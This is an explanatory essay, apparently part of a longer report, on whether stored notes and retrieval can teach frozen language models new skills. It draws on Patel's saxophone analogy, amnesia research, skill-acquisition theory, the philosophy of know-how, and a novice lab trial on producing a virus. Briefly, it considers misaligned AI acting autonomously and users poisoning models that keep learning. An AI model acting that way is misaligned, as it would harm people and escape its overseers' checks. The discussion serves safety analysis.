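# Facts, skills and the limits of retrieval in AI systems

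## The claim that stored notes cannot teach an AI new skills

ChatGPT, Claude and similar AI systems run on language models, programs that developers train on very large amounts of text. Training normally stops when a model is released, but users and companies can still give it new information in written notes that they include each time they use it. Researchers disagree about how far reading such notes can replace practice. The answer affects how much work AI systems can take over and how much harm one could do if it acted on its own.

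Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, published a well-known analogy for this claim in June 2025, in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any mental work a person can.) A child learns the saxophone by blowing, listening to the sound and adjusting. Patel imagines a school where a pupil gets one attempt, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes detailed instructions about what went wrong. The next pupil reads the instructions and tries to play Charlie Parker. When he fails, the teacher improves the instructions for the next one. Patel thinks nobody would ever learn the saxophone this way, however good the instructions became, and that users have no other way to teach language models.

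Patel's complaint came from his own work. By his estimate, he had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools for his podcast that used models to make automatic transcripts readable, pick clips for social media and help write essays. He rated the results five out of ten. His human editors had become very good over time because they noticed small things about the audience and his taste and changed how they worked. The models did not improve this way, and he kept paying a person to do the transcripts.

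Patel returned to the saxophone analogy in August 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. In this version, the pupils write the notes themselves, each for the next in an endless line. This fits current practice better because many AI systems now keep their own notes in text files from one session to the next. Patel still concludes that no sequence of notes would let a pupil who had never touched a saxophone play well on the first try.

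### How a released model takes in information

Patel's transcript job illustrates the parts of such a system. A producer gives a language model the raw transcript of an interview and wants a version that is pleasant to read and in the show's style.

The model's own knowledge and skills are stored in its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them little by little until the output is useful. The model's grammar and its sense of what makes a paragraph readable both come from these weights. A *frozen model*'s weights do not change while it is in use, so it starts on the show's two-hundredth transcript with the same weights it had for the first.

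The model has to get anything particular to the show through its *context window*, the text it can take into account at one time. The producer's instructions, the raw transcript and the model's replies so far all share this space. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had room for about 25 novels, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news publication Transformer. Examples placed in the window often improve the model's work at once without changing its weights, which researchers call *in-context learning*. For example, when Patel wrote essays with a model, its first four paragraphs or so were bad, but after he rewrote one and showed it the result, its next suggestions were good. The improvement was lost when the session ended. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes the weights and the context window as two enormous memories with no path from one to the other.

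Two techniques work around the gap. In *retrieval augmentation*, a program searches a text store for relevant passages and places them in the context window before the model answers. If a guest mentions an obscure chemist, the program can find the last episode that mentioned the name, and the model can copy the spelling. A *memory store* keeps notes, records or documents outside the model from one session to the next. After a session, the model or the producer might add the line "keep the guest's jokes, cut the host's", and the next session would begin with that line in the window. When Claude seems to remember a user, it is drawing on such a database. Transformer compares Claude to the hero of *Memento*, who cannot form memories and tattoos clues on his skin.

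A model becomes an *agent* when software runs it in a loop with tools to take many steps towards a goal. An agent could download the recording, have another program transcribe it, edit the text, check the names on the web and send the draft to the producer. The result of each step goes into the context window before the next step begins. Because a long job overflows the window, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, periodically replaces the session so far with a summary, which serves as a memory store.

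The producer could also change the weights. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model, in this case perhaps on a thousand pairs of raw and edited transcripts. A popular, inexpensive version leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones, which take up about as much memory as a short phone video. In *reinforcement learning*, the model edits many transcripts, a person or program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make the kind of editing that scored well more likely. Both normally happen in separate training runs, not while the model is doing the job.

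*Continual learning*, meaning lasting improvement from experience while a system is in use, would remove that separation. After six months, the model would edit the show's transcripts better than in its first week, without anyone arranging a training run. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, reads Patel as asking for a model that notices how it failed and updates its own weights. In *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, Lambert distinguishes this from the more frequent releases of retrained models that he expects from companies in the next few years. The main technical obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*. A network spreads what it has learned over all its weights, so training on something new tends to overwrite something old. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that a system that learned as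 people do would also have to gather its own training data from whatever it encountered and work out for itself what problem it was solving. He did not think anyone had demonstrated this.

### The argument in four steps

Some people draw a reassuring conclusion about safety from this picture. Laid out in full, their argument runs:

1. Facts and skills are different kinds of knowledge.
2. Retrieval augmentation and memory stores supply only facts.
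3. A frozen model therefore cannot gain skills after its release.
4. Dangerous autonomy, the ability of an AI agent to do serious harm over many steps without human direction, requires gaining them.

If all four hold, an agent with frozen weights is less dangerous than its store of notes would suggest, however large the store grows.

The opening premise relies on an old distinction in psychology between *declarative knowledge*, knowing that something is so, and *procedural knowledge*, knowing how to do something. A *skill* is the ability to perform a kind of task reliably, including on new cases. A person can know every fingering on the saxophone and still be unable to play. But the argument holds only if text cannot close this gap, and if the gap exists in language models as well as in people. The saxophone example makes the gap look wide because playing is physical, while the jobs that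 disappointed Patel were all, as he says himself, language in and language out. The next two sections cover how people acquire skills and whether skills can be written down.

The claim depends on what counts as a fact. "Cut the filler words, then start a new paragraph at each change of topic" is a procedure, and any memory store can hold it. A defender of the claim has to reply that a model may read these steps and still not be able to carry them out well. Patel's own reason for the claim is that experience on a job is largely tacit, meaning that the person who has it cannot put it fully into words, and that summarizing it loses too much. He makes an exception for software engineering because so much of that work is already text.

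His evidence is mixed. Claude Code would often undo an improvement to a program that he and it had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for the improvement. One more sentence in the summary would have prevented that, so the example is weak evidence about the limits of notes. His editors' feel for what an audience will like is a much better example, since it is hard to imagine a document that could contain it. Writers at the venture capital firm a16z made a similar distinction in April 2026. They argued that in-context learning is enough where the answer, or part of it, already exists somewhere. They also reported a growing view among researchers that models need to update their weights for genuine discovery, for adversarial problems such as computer security, and for knowledge too tacit to express. Later sections test the claim by looking at what retrieval changes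 inside a model and at experiments that give models written procedures.

Even if text carries only facts, this would prevent a frozen model from gaining skills only if the model can receive nothing but text and lacked the skills to begin with. The pupils in Patel's example have never played the instrument, but a released model has already trained on a great deal of human writing, and a stored note may be enough to point it towards something it can already do. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that context and stored memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes.

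Patel considered ways to update a model's weights after release. He granted that a smarter model might take a piece of broad feedback, invent practice problems for itself and train on them, but he thought this sounded very hard and doubted it would work across different kinds of task. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) essay. He guessed that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to what reinforcement learning does. On this view, current AI systems judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each attempt. Greenblatt called these differences of degree and said both were shrinking. For the podcast, he thought ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's problem, but that no company had yet made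 this easy to do.

Other researchers are divided. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a serious barrier. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has gone into business on a similar belief. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview from October 2026, he and Khurram Javed argue that the world is too complex for any agent to learn in advance, so it must keep learning from its own experience. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, however, predicted that continual learning would be solved in a satisfying way during 2026. Patel has also debated learning an unfamiliar subject from text with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The sections on that subject and on training skills into the weights test this part of the argument.

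### From usefulness to danger

Patel did not conclude that this limit makes AI safe. The June 2025 essay is about economic value and when to expect AGI. In it, Patel estimates that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped that day. Patel gives even odds to AI doing a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and to AI learning on the job as easily as a person by 2032. Patel also calls misaligned superintelligence in 2028 "totally plausible" and preparing for it sensible. An employer's reasons for not hiring a model are a poor guide to the harm it could do, because an employer wants reliable work in the firm's particular style, and an attacker may need neither.

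When Patel does write about safety, in August 2026, he worries about models that keep learning rather than frozen ones. Regulators and companies mostly test a model once, before release, and he points out that such a test means little if the weights change every day. Users might also slip malicious tendencies into a model that learns from all of them. These are good reasons to think a frozen model is easier to check, but they do not show that it is harmless.

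In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel expected companies to release something they would call continual learning within a year, but thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. In June he had predicted that solving the problem would suddenly make models much more valuable. He now expected gradual progress, with rivals quickly copying whichever company solved it first. He also called it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's basic ability to learn could discover how to build AGI.

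Less than a year later, he had largely accepted this view. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and systems at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind because AI had solved open problems in mathematics so quickly, and because he thinks AI research, like mathematics, offers many results that a computer can check. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still holds that the missing ability to learn makes models less productive, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, but cannot be his video editor.

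The two positions are compatible because developers can put skills into the weights before release. In June 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel described this as the companies' main research bet. The bet is that training models on millions of checkable tasks will give them a general ability to solve problems. An agent trained this way might never learn a video editor's job but might already have the skills a harmful project requires. Whether it would depends on the kind of harm and the skills that harm requires, which the section on dangerous autonomy examines case by case.

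## How people learn facts and skills

The best evidence that facts and skills are different kinds of knowledge comes from people who, after surgery or illness, could still learn one but not the other. In 1953 William Scoville, a neurosurgeon in Hartford, Connecticut, operated on a 27-year-old assembly-line worker whose epilepsy had left him unable to work. Scoville removed tissue from the inner side of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. The operation controlled the seizures, but the patient, known to researchers as H.M., could no longer remember new events once his attention moved on. His measured IQ rose from 104 to 117, presumably because he was having fewer seizures.

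Brenda Milner, a psychologist in Montreal, began studying H.M. in 1955. In her autobiography for the Society for Neuroscience, she recalls that he once kept the number 584 in mind for at least 15 minutes by repeating it and recombining its digits. As soon as a new topic distracted him, he forgot the whole episode. Milner wondered whether long practice might succeed where a single exposure failed, so she took two learning tasks to Hartford and spent three days working on them with him.

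One task was a maze with 28 points at which H.M. had to choose a direction. He forgot the beginning by the time he reached the end, and he made no progress in 252 attempts, according to Psychology Wizard's *Scoville & Milner (1957)*, a study guide for students. In the other task, he traced a path between the double outlines of a five-pointed star while seeing the star and his hand only in a mirror. Most people move the wrong way at the points of the star and improve slowly. H.M. improved too. In this experiment, which Milner published in 1962, he made about 30 errors on his first attempt, 20 on the second and 10 by the seventh, according to the study guide's rounded figures. He began the second day with about 25 errors but fell below 10 almost at once, and on the third day he made fewer than five each time. After 30 trials, he had no idea that he had done the task before.

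In *Intact acquisition and long-term retention of mirror-tracing skill in Alzheimer's disease* (1993), Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues found that patients with Alzheimer's disease or amnesia (severe memory loss) learned mirror tracing as well as healthy people did and could apply the skill to a different pattern. H.M. still had the skill a year later.

People with amnesia can learn skills of perception as well as skills of movement such as mirror tracing. In 1980 Neal Cohen and Larry Squire had amnesic patients read words in mirror image. The patients sped up at the same rate as people with normal memory and kept the gain for at least three months. When words were repeated, the people with normal memory did better because they could also remember the words. Cohen and Squire distinguished "knowing how" from "knowing that", and the two kinds of knowledge came to be called "procedural" and "declarative".

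A single memory system could still explain these results. Perhaps tracing a star takes less memory than recalling the session, so a damaged system can manage the tracing but not the recall. To rule this out, researchers needed patients with the opposite problem, and Barbara Knowlton, Jennifer Mangels and Squire found them in 1996. They used a game in which the player sees one, two or three of four tarot cards and predicts rain or sunshine. According to *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?*, one card goes with rain 75% of the time, another goes with sunshine 75% of the time, and the other two favor one outcome only 57% of the time. Remembering any single round helps little, and players improve gradually from being told whether they were right.

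Amnesic patients learned to predict the weather from combinations of cards as well as healthy people did, but remembered little about the session. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which disrupts a deep brain structure called the striatum, remembered the session well but failed to learn the predictions. If the two tasks differed only in difficulty, no group should have failed only at the easier one. *Effect of emotion on hippocampal-dependent associative binding* reports that amnesic patients matched healthy players for at least the first 50 rounds. Healthy players may eventually start memorizing the combinations, since there are only 14.

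The separation between learning facts and learning skills is not absolute. H.M. could draw an accurate floor plan of a bungalow he had moved into five years after his operation, presumably because he walked through its rooms every day. Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968) reported that he learned very simple mazes extremely slowly and remembered some of what he learned. These mazes had few enough turns to hold in mind at once. Glisky and Schacter (1988), in *Long-Term Retention of Computer Learning by Patients with Memory Disorders*, found that amnesic patients could learn to operate a computer, a task that involves both commands and procedures.

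### What H.M. needed to hear every day

The philosopher Jason Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer think psychologists drew too strong a conclusion from H.M.'s star-drawing task. In *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (2013), they point out that H.M. received spoken instructions each time he did the task, and that he used them while drawing even though he forgot them afterward. Shumita Roy and Norman Park taught amnesic patients to use unfamiliar tools whose purpose nobody could guess by looking at them. The patients handled the tools better from day to day, but only if someone explained every day what each tool was and how to use it. Stanley and Krakauer do not think a person who needs such an explanation has the skill.

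Stanley and Krakauer argue that H.M. gained *motor acuity*, meaning smoother and less variable movement. On their account, a skill also requires knowledge of which action to choose, and both grow with practice. A healthy person who keeps using an unfamiliar tool may notice that a certain posture works better, remember it, and then become more precise in that posture. An amnesic patient improves only in precision. In *Knowledge and skill*, van Dijk and Bongers (2013) replied that this argument still separates knowledge from skill and ranks knowledge higher, which is close to the picture Stanley and Krakauer set out to reject.

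H.M. presumably heard much the same instructions on the first day as on the third, so they cannot explain why he drew better on the third. Something in him changed that he could not report. But given the objection, his case does not support the stronger idea that a skill requires no facts, and most skills that matter at work depend on choosing well among many possible actions.

### How an instruction becomes a habit

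In 1982, John Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, developed a detailed theory of how people get from instructions to skill. He built it into a computer model of human thinking called ACT*, whose successor is ACT-R. In *Skill Acquisition*, Anderson (1985) holds that everything a person learns starts in declarative form, as instructions, examples or descriptions. Procedural knowledge consists of *production rules*, which pair a condition with an action in the form "if this is the goal and that is the situation, do such and such."

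A beginner has no rules for the new task, only very general ones, such as "if there is a worked example of a similar problem, copy its form." The learner uses these rules to *interpret* the instructions by recalling a fact, working out what it implies, and acting. This is slow, and having to hold the facts in mind throughout leads to slips. With practice, the mind *compiles* the sequence, merging rules that apply one after another into a single rule for this task, with the recalled fact built in.

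A keyboard shortcut shows the arithmetic. In the text editor Emacs, holding down the control key and pressing D erases a letter. A user who has just read this in the manual and wants to erase a letter goes through four steps:

1. A general rule applies: if the goal is an edit and no key comes to mind, try to recall the command for it.
2. Memory supplies the fact that control-D erases a letter.
3. Another general rule applies: if a recalled fact names the command for the goal, make typing that command the new goal.
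4. A rule the user already has for keyboards applies: if the goal is to type a control command, hold down the control key and press the letter.

Merging the rules in steps 1 and 3 removes the recall between them, because the new rule already contains the recalled shortcut: if the goal is to erase a letter, make typing control-D the new goal. Merging that rule with the one in step 4 reduces the remaining two steps to one: if the goal is to erase a letter, hold down control and press D. The user can still tell a colleague the shortcut but no longer needs to recall it to use it.

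The compiled rule works in only one direction, so it would not help the user answer the question "What does control-D do?" *The Role of Examples and Rules* (Anderson, Fincham and Douglass, 1997) cites an experiment with the programming language LISP that found this asymmetry. Some participants practiced predicting what a piece of code would produce, others practiced writing code to produce a given result, and both groups became much more fluent in the direction they had practiced. A later experiment replicated the asymmetry but found some carryover to the other direction.

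Anderson's own evidence came largely from people learning LISP. In one exercise they defined a small function, and in the next they defined a similar but more complex one. The median time to type the outline of the definition fell from 237 seconds to 96, and the median number of errors in it fell from two to none. Compilation would produce this improvement, but so would remembering the first solution and adapting it.

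Anderson's experiments with text editors are harder to explain that way. If skills consist of rules, practice on one program should help with another to the extent that the two share rules, even when the keystrokes differ. Mark Singley and Anderson trained people on two old editors that work line by line. The commands had different names, but the task had nearly the same structure, and people who switched between the two were almost as fast as people who had stayed with one. Practice on these editors helped much less with Emacs, which works on the whole screen. Four days of retyping a marked-up text gave people nearly as much of a head start on Emacs, probably because it taught them to read the editing marks.

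Singley and Anderson then made a version called Perverse Emacs, in which they shuffled the keys so that control-D, for example, moved down a line. People who had used ordinary Emacs for two days were slower on their first day with the shuffled keys than people who kept the normal ones, but far faster than they had been as beginners. After two days with the shuffled keys, they returned to ordinary Emacs and picked up about where they had left off. Most of what they had learned was evidently more general than the specific key assignments.

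### The power law of practice

Compilation removes steps, but people keep getting faster after the steps are gone. The improvement follows a regular curve, the *power law of practice*. If T is the time a task takes on the Nth attempt, then

T = a + b × N^(−c)

Here a is the shortest time the person could reach, b is how much longer than that the first attempt takes, and c sets how fast the person learns. Suppose a is 1 second, b is 8 seconds and c is 0.5. The first attempt takes 9 seconds, the fourth takes 5, the 16th takes 3 and the 64th takes 2. Every time the number of attempts quadruples, the gap to the limit halves, so the gains from practice shrink over time. Researchers have found curves like this in activities from rolling cigars to proving geometry theorems. Anderson explained the curve by adding a strength to each production rule. A rule gains strength each time it applies successfully,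 and a stronger rule applies faster.

### Skill as a store of past cases

The psychologist Gordon Logan derived the same curve from an almost opposite idea. In *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (1988), he proposed that practice leaves the method unchanged and adds memories of particular cases. Children first add small numbers by counting, which is slow but reliable. After enough sums, they remember that 6 and 7 make 13 and stop counting, though they still could. For Logan, a performance is automatic when the person retrieves a past solution in a single step.

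Logan assumed that paying attention to something is enough to store it in memory, that paying attention to it again is enough to bring back what went with it before, and that the mind stores each encounter separately. When a familiar problem comes up, all its stored traces and the original method start at once, and whichever finishes first provides the answer. The more traces there are, the sooner the fastest is likely to finish. Similarly, one die averages 3.5, the lower of two averages about 2.5, the lowest of three about 2.0, and the lowest of four about 1.8. Each extra die lowers the expected minimum, but by less than the one before. Logan proved that this produces a power law for a broad class of distributions. He also predicted that a person's times would become less variable along a curve with the same value of c, which no other theory of skill predicted. In his simulations, memory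 finished before the original method about four times out of five once a problem had come up 16 times.

In Logan's theory, the thinking itself doesn't have to improve with practice, and "all that changes is the knowledge base." On this view, some of what looks like procedural knowledge is fast access to stored cases. Logan expected little of the gain from practice to carry over to new items. For example, memorizing every sum of single digits does not make a child better at counting.

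Later experiments support part of this. In 1997 Timothy Rickard, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, had people practice invented arithmetic problems until they knew the answers. They had switched completely from calculating to remembering by about the 60th exposure to each problem, and what they learned was highly specific to those problems. But the power law held only for calculating and remembering separately, not for practice as a whole, which counts against Logan's race between the two. Other researchers have since applied the idea of stored cases to reading and typing, and *Motor control for instance* extends it to hand movement and balance.

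Stored answers cannot explain every gain from practice. Jean McKendree and Anderson had people work out the results of pairs of LISP functions over four days. People saw some pairs three times as often as others, but saw each single function equally often. Every problem used new data, so remembering old answers could not help. People took 6.55 seconds on the frequent pairs and 8.61 seconds on the rare ones. They seem to have learned how to apply the combination itself, as Anderson's theory predicts. People probably rely on remembered cases when problems repeat and on compiled rules when only the form of the problem repeats.

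### H.M. and the frozen model

H.M. got better at mirror drawing but did not remember practicing it. A frozen model with a memory store seems to have the opposite problem. It can add notes for years, but its skills are in its weights, which don't change with use.

In Anderson's terms, such a model never gets past interpretation. Suppose an agent's store contains a note that a certain company writes dates with the day first. For every invoice, the agent has to find the note, place it in the context window and apply it, so the thousandth invoice takes as many steps as the first. A human clerk would have compiled the rule within a day or two. Like the amnesic patients with the strange tools, the agent needs its instructions again at the start of each session, though it can look them up itself. It is also as likely to fail as a beginner, who may overlook the instruction or misread how it applies.

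The comparison between H.M. and a frozen model is flawed because his operation separated learning facts from learning skills, while freezing a model separates what it learned before its release from what comes afterward. The weights, learned before release, hold both skills and facts, such as the capital of France. A memory store filled afterward can also hold both facts and procedures.

Staying at the stage of interpretation also hinders a model less than it hinders a person. People are slow and make mistakes at this stage largely because they can hold only a few things in mind, whereas a long context window can hold a whole manual. If Stanley and Krakauer are right that skill combines knowing which action to choose with precision in carrying it out, a note can supply the knowledge but not the precision. A note is therefore enough for cutting a host's jokes, since any current model can delete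 a sentence, but not for playing the saxophone.

Logan's theory is the most encouraging one for memory stores, because it makes retrieval the basis of some human skill. An agent that saves each solved problem and looks it up when the problem returns is doing roughly what an adult does with single-digit sums. In Logan's theory, however, people recall the old answer just by attending to the problem, while an agent has to search for the right record and may find the wrong one. More importantly, a remembered answer does little for a new problem, and a skill has to cover new cases. On a new case, Logan's learners go back to the method they started with, and a frozen model falls back on whatever its weights already allow. A store of past solutions should therefore help most in repetitive work, such as filling in the same forms for the same clients, and least where each case calls for a method the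 model never had.

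## Whether a skill can be written down

Besides past solutions, a memory store can hold methods written out as steps. Philosophers have debated since the 1940s whether reading such steps can give anyone a skill. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Gilbert Ryle (1945) argued that knowing how to do something is different from knowing facts. He was attacking what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that a person who acts intelligently first considers some truth or rule and then puts it into practice.

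Ryle imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule, tactic and trick he can think of. The opponent memorizes them all but may still play stupidly, because the right maxim may not occur to him when he needs it, or he may not see that it fits the position or how to apply it. An AI agent that has to find and apply a stored note can fail at the same two steps. Ryle concluded that "knowledge-how cannot be built up by accumulation of pieces of knowledge-that", which is very close to the claim that stored notes cannot teach an AI new skills.

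### Achilles and his notebook

Ryle took one of his examples from a short dialogue, Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). Achilles has written down part of an argument from Euclid:

- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not that Z follows, and he challenges Achilles to force him to accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it, has Achilles write it down, and still does not accept Z. So Achilles adds D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. When the narrator passes by some months later, the notebook is nearly full and the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps.

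The Tortoise accepts every premise in the notebook but never draws the conclusion, and adding another premise cannot make him draw it. Ryle, who retold the story with a dull pupil and a patient teacher, held that knowing a rule of inference means being able to perform an operation, not having one more piece of information.

One reply is that a person who accepts "if A and B, then Z", accepts A and B, and still does not accept Z has not understood the word "if". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* notes that this reply depends on a controversial theory of meaning. Even if the theory is right, it does not help Achilles, because understanding "if" would then include a disposition to draw the inference, which the Tortoise cannot get from the notebook.

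### The regress

Ryle turned the same difficulty into a general argument, and in *The Concept of Mind* (Ryle, 1949) he called it the crucial objection to the legend. Philosophers disagree about how to reconstruct it. One version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy needs roughly these premises:

1. Anyone who does something uses knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some fact.
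3. To use a fact, a person has to consider it.
4. Considering a fact is itself something a person does.

Ryle argued that the intellectualist view, that knowing how to do something consists in knowing a fact, leads to an infinite regress. Suppose a chess player uses his knowledge of how to move a knight. If that knowledge is knowledge of a fact, he has to consider the fact before he moves. But he also needs to know how to consider it, which means considering another fact first, and so on without end, so he could never move the knight. Since people do move knights, at least one premise is false, and Ryle rejected the intellectualist one.

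Most critics reject the premise that using a fact requires considering it. Carl Ginet observed in 1975 that a person leaving a room uses the knowledge that turning the knob opens the door, but doesn't have to think about it. In 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson restricted the premise that actions require know-how to intentional actions. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses know-how, unlike a clumsy man who tumbles by accident. If a driver can take in the fact that a light is red without intending to, he needs no know-how for that, and the regress stops. Stanley added in *Know How* (2011) that if using a fact counts as an action, then so should using one's know-how, which would leave Ryle with a regress of his own.

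In Ryle's defense, Brian Weatherson argued in 2017 that applying the right maxim can be intelligent whether or not it is done intentionally. If every intelligent performance requires know-how, the regress starts again. Ellen Fridland argues in *Problems with Intellectualism* that the automatic mechanisms Stanley uses to stop the regress cannot account for skillful action.

The dispute is still open for people. A frozen model with a memory store is a simpler case, because it does have to consider a stored note before using it. The note has no effect until it is in the context window. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* stresses that Ryle's target was the idea that a separate act of apprehending truths lies behind every intelligent performance. That idea is doubtful for a chess player, but it fairly describes an agent that loads a rule and then applies it.

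Even so, the agent does not get stuck, because training gave its weights the ability to turn the text in the context window into output without a further note on how to use notes. Ryle's argument therefore proves that notes cannot supply the ability to use notes, but it leaves open how much a reader who already has that ability can get from them.

Ryle thought written rules were useful to people who are still learning, and called them "banisters for toddlers". He also thought that knowing a fact requires know-how. A man might be able to recite a list of road distances that includes the one from Oxford to Henley. If he is told how far Nettlebed is from Henley and still cannot work out how far it is from Oxford, Ryle would not say that he really knows the distance from Oxford to Henley. Ryle called being able only to recite a fact the "museum-possession" of knowledge, as opposed to its possession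 in a workshop. If he is right, an agent cannot make good use of stored facts without having skills.

### Knowing a way to swim

The best-known modern defense of the view Ryle attacked is Stanley and Williamson's. They argue that knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing that a particular way of riding is a way for you to ride one. They rely partly on grammar. "She knows how to" is the same kind of construction as "she knows where to" and "she knows when to", and knowing where to buy stamps is clearly knowing a fact. They also distinguish know-how from ability, since a ski instructor may know how to perform a stunt that she cannot perform herself.

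The obvious objection is that someone can know a fact of this kind without having the skill. An instructor points to a swimmer and correctly tells a beginner that she could swim that way too. The beginner now knows that this is a way for her to swim, but she still can't swim. Stanley and Williamson reply that she knows the fact in the wrong manner. A man may see in a mirror that somebody's trousers are on fire, but reach for water only when he realizes that the trousers are his own. Similarly, they say, a swimmer grasps the fact about swimming under a *practical mode of presentation*, while the beginner has grasped it only by observation.

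Many philosophers found practical modes of presentation obscure or suspected that they were know-how under another name. Stanley later tried to do without them. He suggested that the beginner has learned only how she could swim after training, whereas a swimmer knows how she can swim in her present physical state. In *Practical modes of presentation*, Glick (2015) argued that such modes could not solve the problem and gave a counterexample to Stanley's alternative. Mary, a skilled swimmer, loses her memory of how she swims. Someone shows her a recording of herself swimming the day before and tells her that this is how she can swim in her present state. She believes this, and it is true, but she would still drown if she tried to swim.

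Carlotta Pavese has done the most to explain what a practical mode of presentation might be. In *Practical Senses* she modeled it on the meaning of a computer program, and in *Practical Representation* (2020) she explains it with an electronic keyboard. If the keyboard's simplest command is pressing a key to play one note, a four-note tune takes four key presses. Another keyboard may have a button that plays the whole tune. The two sets of commands represent the same tune but break it down into different elementary operations. For Pavese, a system represents a task practically when it breaks the task down into operations it can already execute. A system that cannot multiply in one elementary operation, for example, might break multiplication down into steps that include adding.

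Practice can also change the elementary operations by fusing a sequence of movements into a single command, much as compilation merges rules in Anderson's theory. Pavese's account implies that anyone who represents a task practically has the ability to do it, and that the same instructions can be practical for one reader and not for another. Pavese points to people with ideomotor apraxia, a disorder in planning movements, who can explain how to do something but cannot act it out on request. Such a patient may be unable to pick up a telephone when a doctor asks, and then pick it up when it rings.

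Ryle's followers and Pavese disagree about whether the swimmer's extra competence is knowledge of a fact, but they agree that the beginner does not get it from hearing the sentence. The argument about memory stores depends only on this point of agreement.

### Tacit knowledge in the laboratory

The idea of *tacit knowledge*, on which Patel relies, comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. He wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." His favorite example was riding a bicycle. To stay upright at a given tilt, a cyclist must steer along a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists who have never heard of this rule follow it, and learning it does not help anyone to ride. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi described a new machine for blowing light bulbs that he had seen in Hungary. It failed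 for a whole year to produce a single flawless bulb, while an identical machine worked well in Germany.

Laboratory biology is a common example of tacit knowledge, since students traditionally learn sterile technique and the look of healthy cells from a mentor. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment so far on how well beginners manage without one. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience, for 39 four-hour sessions in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy. They received goals but no protocols, chose their materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones,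 and could try each task as often as they liked.

The study randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading language models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the misuse filters off. The other 76 had the internet but no language models. They could use search engines, scientific papers, textbooks, YouTube and existing forum threads, but could not post questions.

The main measure was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%) and five without (6.6%). In growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a gap that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). The people with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling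 the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI lowers the chance of success) to 2.62 (AI more than doubles it).

These figures measure what AI added to the rest of the internet, since both groups could read protocols and watch videos. No group went without instructions, so the trial cannot show how much instructions help, and it does not prove that laboratory skill can't be taught through text. More than half of the novices in the control group, with no teacher, learned to keep human cells alive and multiplying through three transfers to fresh dishes. Hong and colleagues had expected this task to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge. The participants had weeks of practice along with the texts and videos, so the trial does not show that reading alone would have been enough,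 but mentors were evidently less necessary than people had assumed.

Some of the failures came from wrong information rather than missing tacit knowledge. In the DNA task, the models often gave participants incorrect sequences and reagents. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may convey things like sterile technique better than text does. Perhaps some of what Polanyi called tacit is only hard to put into words, and video can record it.

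Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. The trial also used models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 becoming available during the sixth week. Models have improved a great deal since, so the estimate of what AI adds is out of date. The result for novices working from texts, videos and practice does not depend on the models and should still hold.

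### A program on a disk

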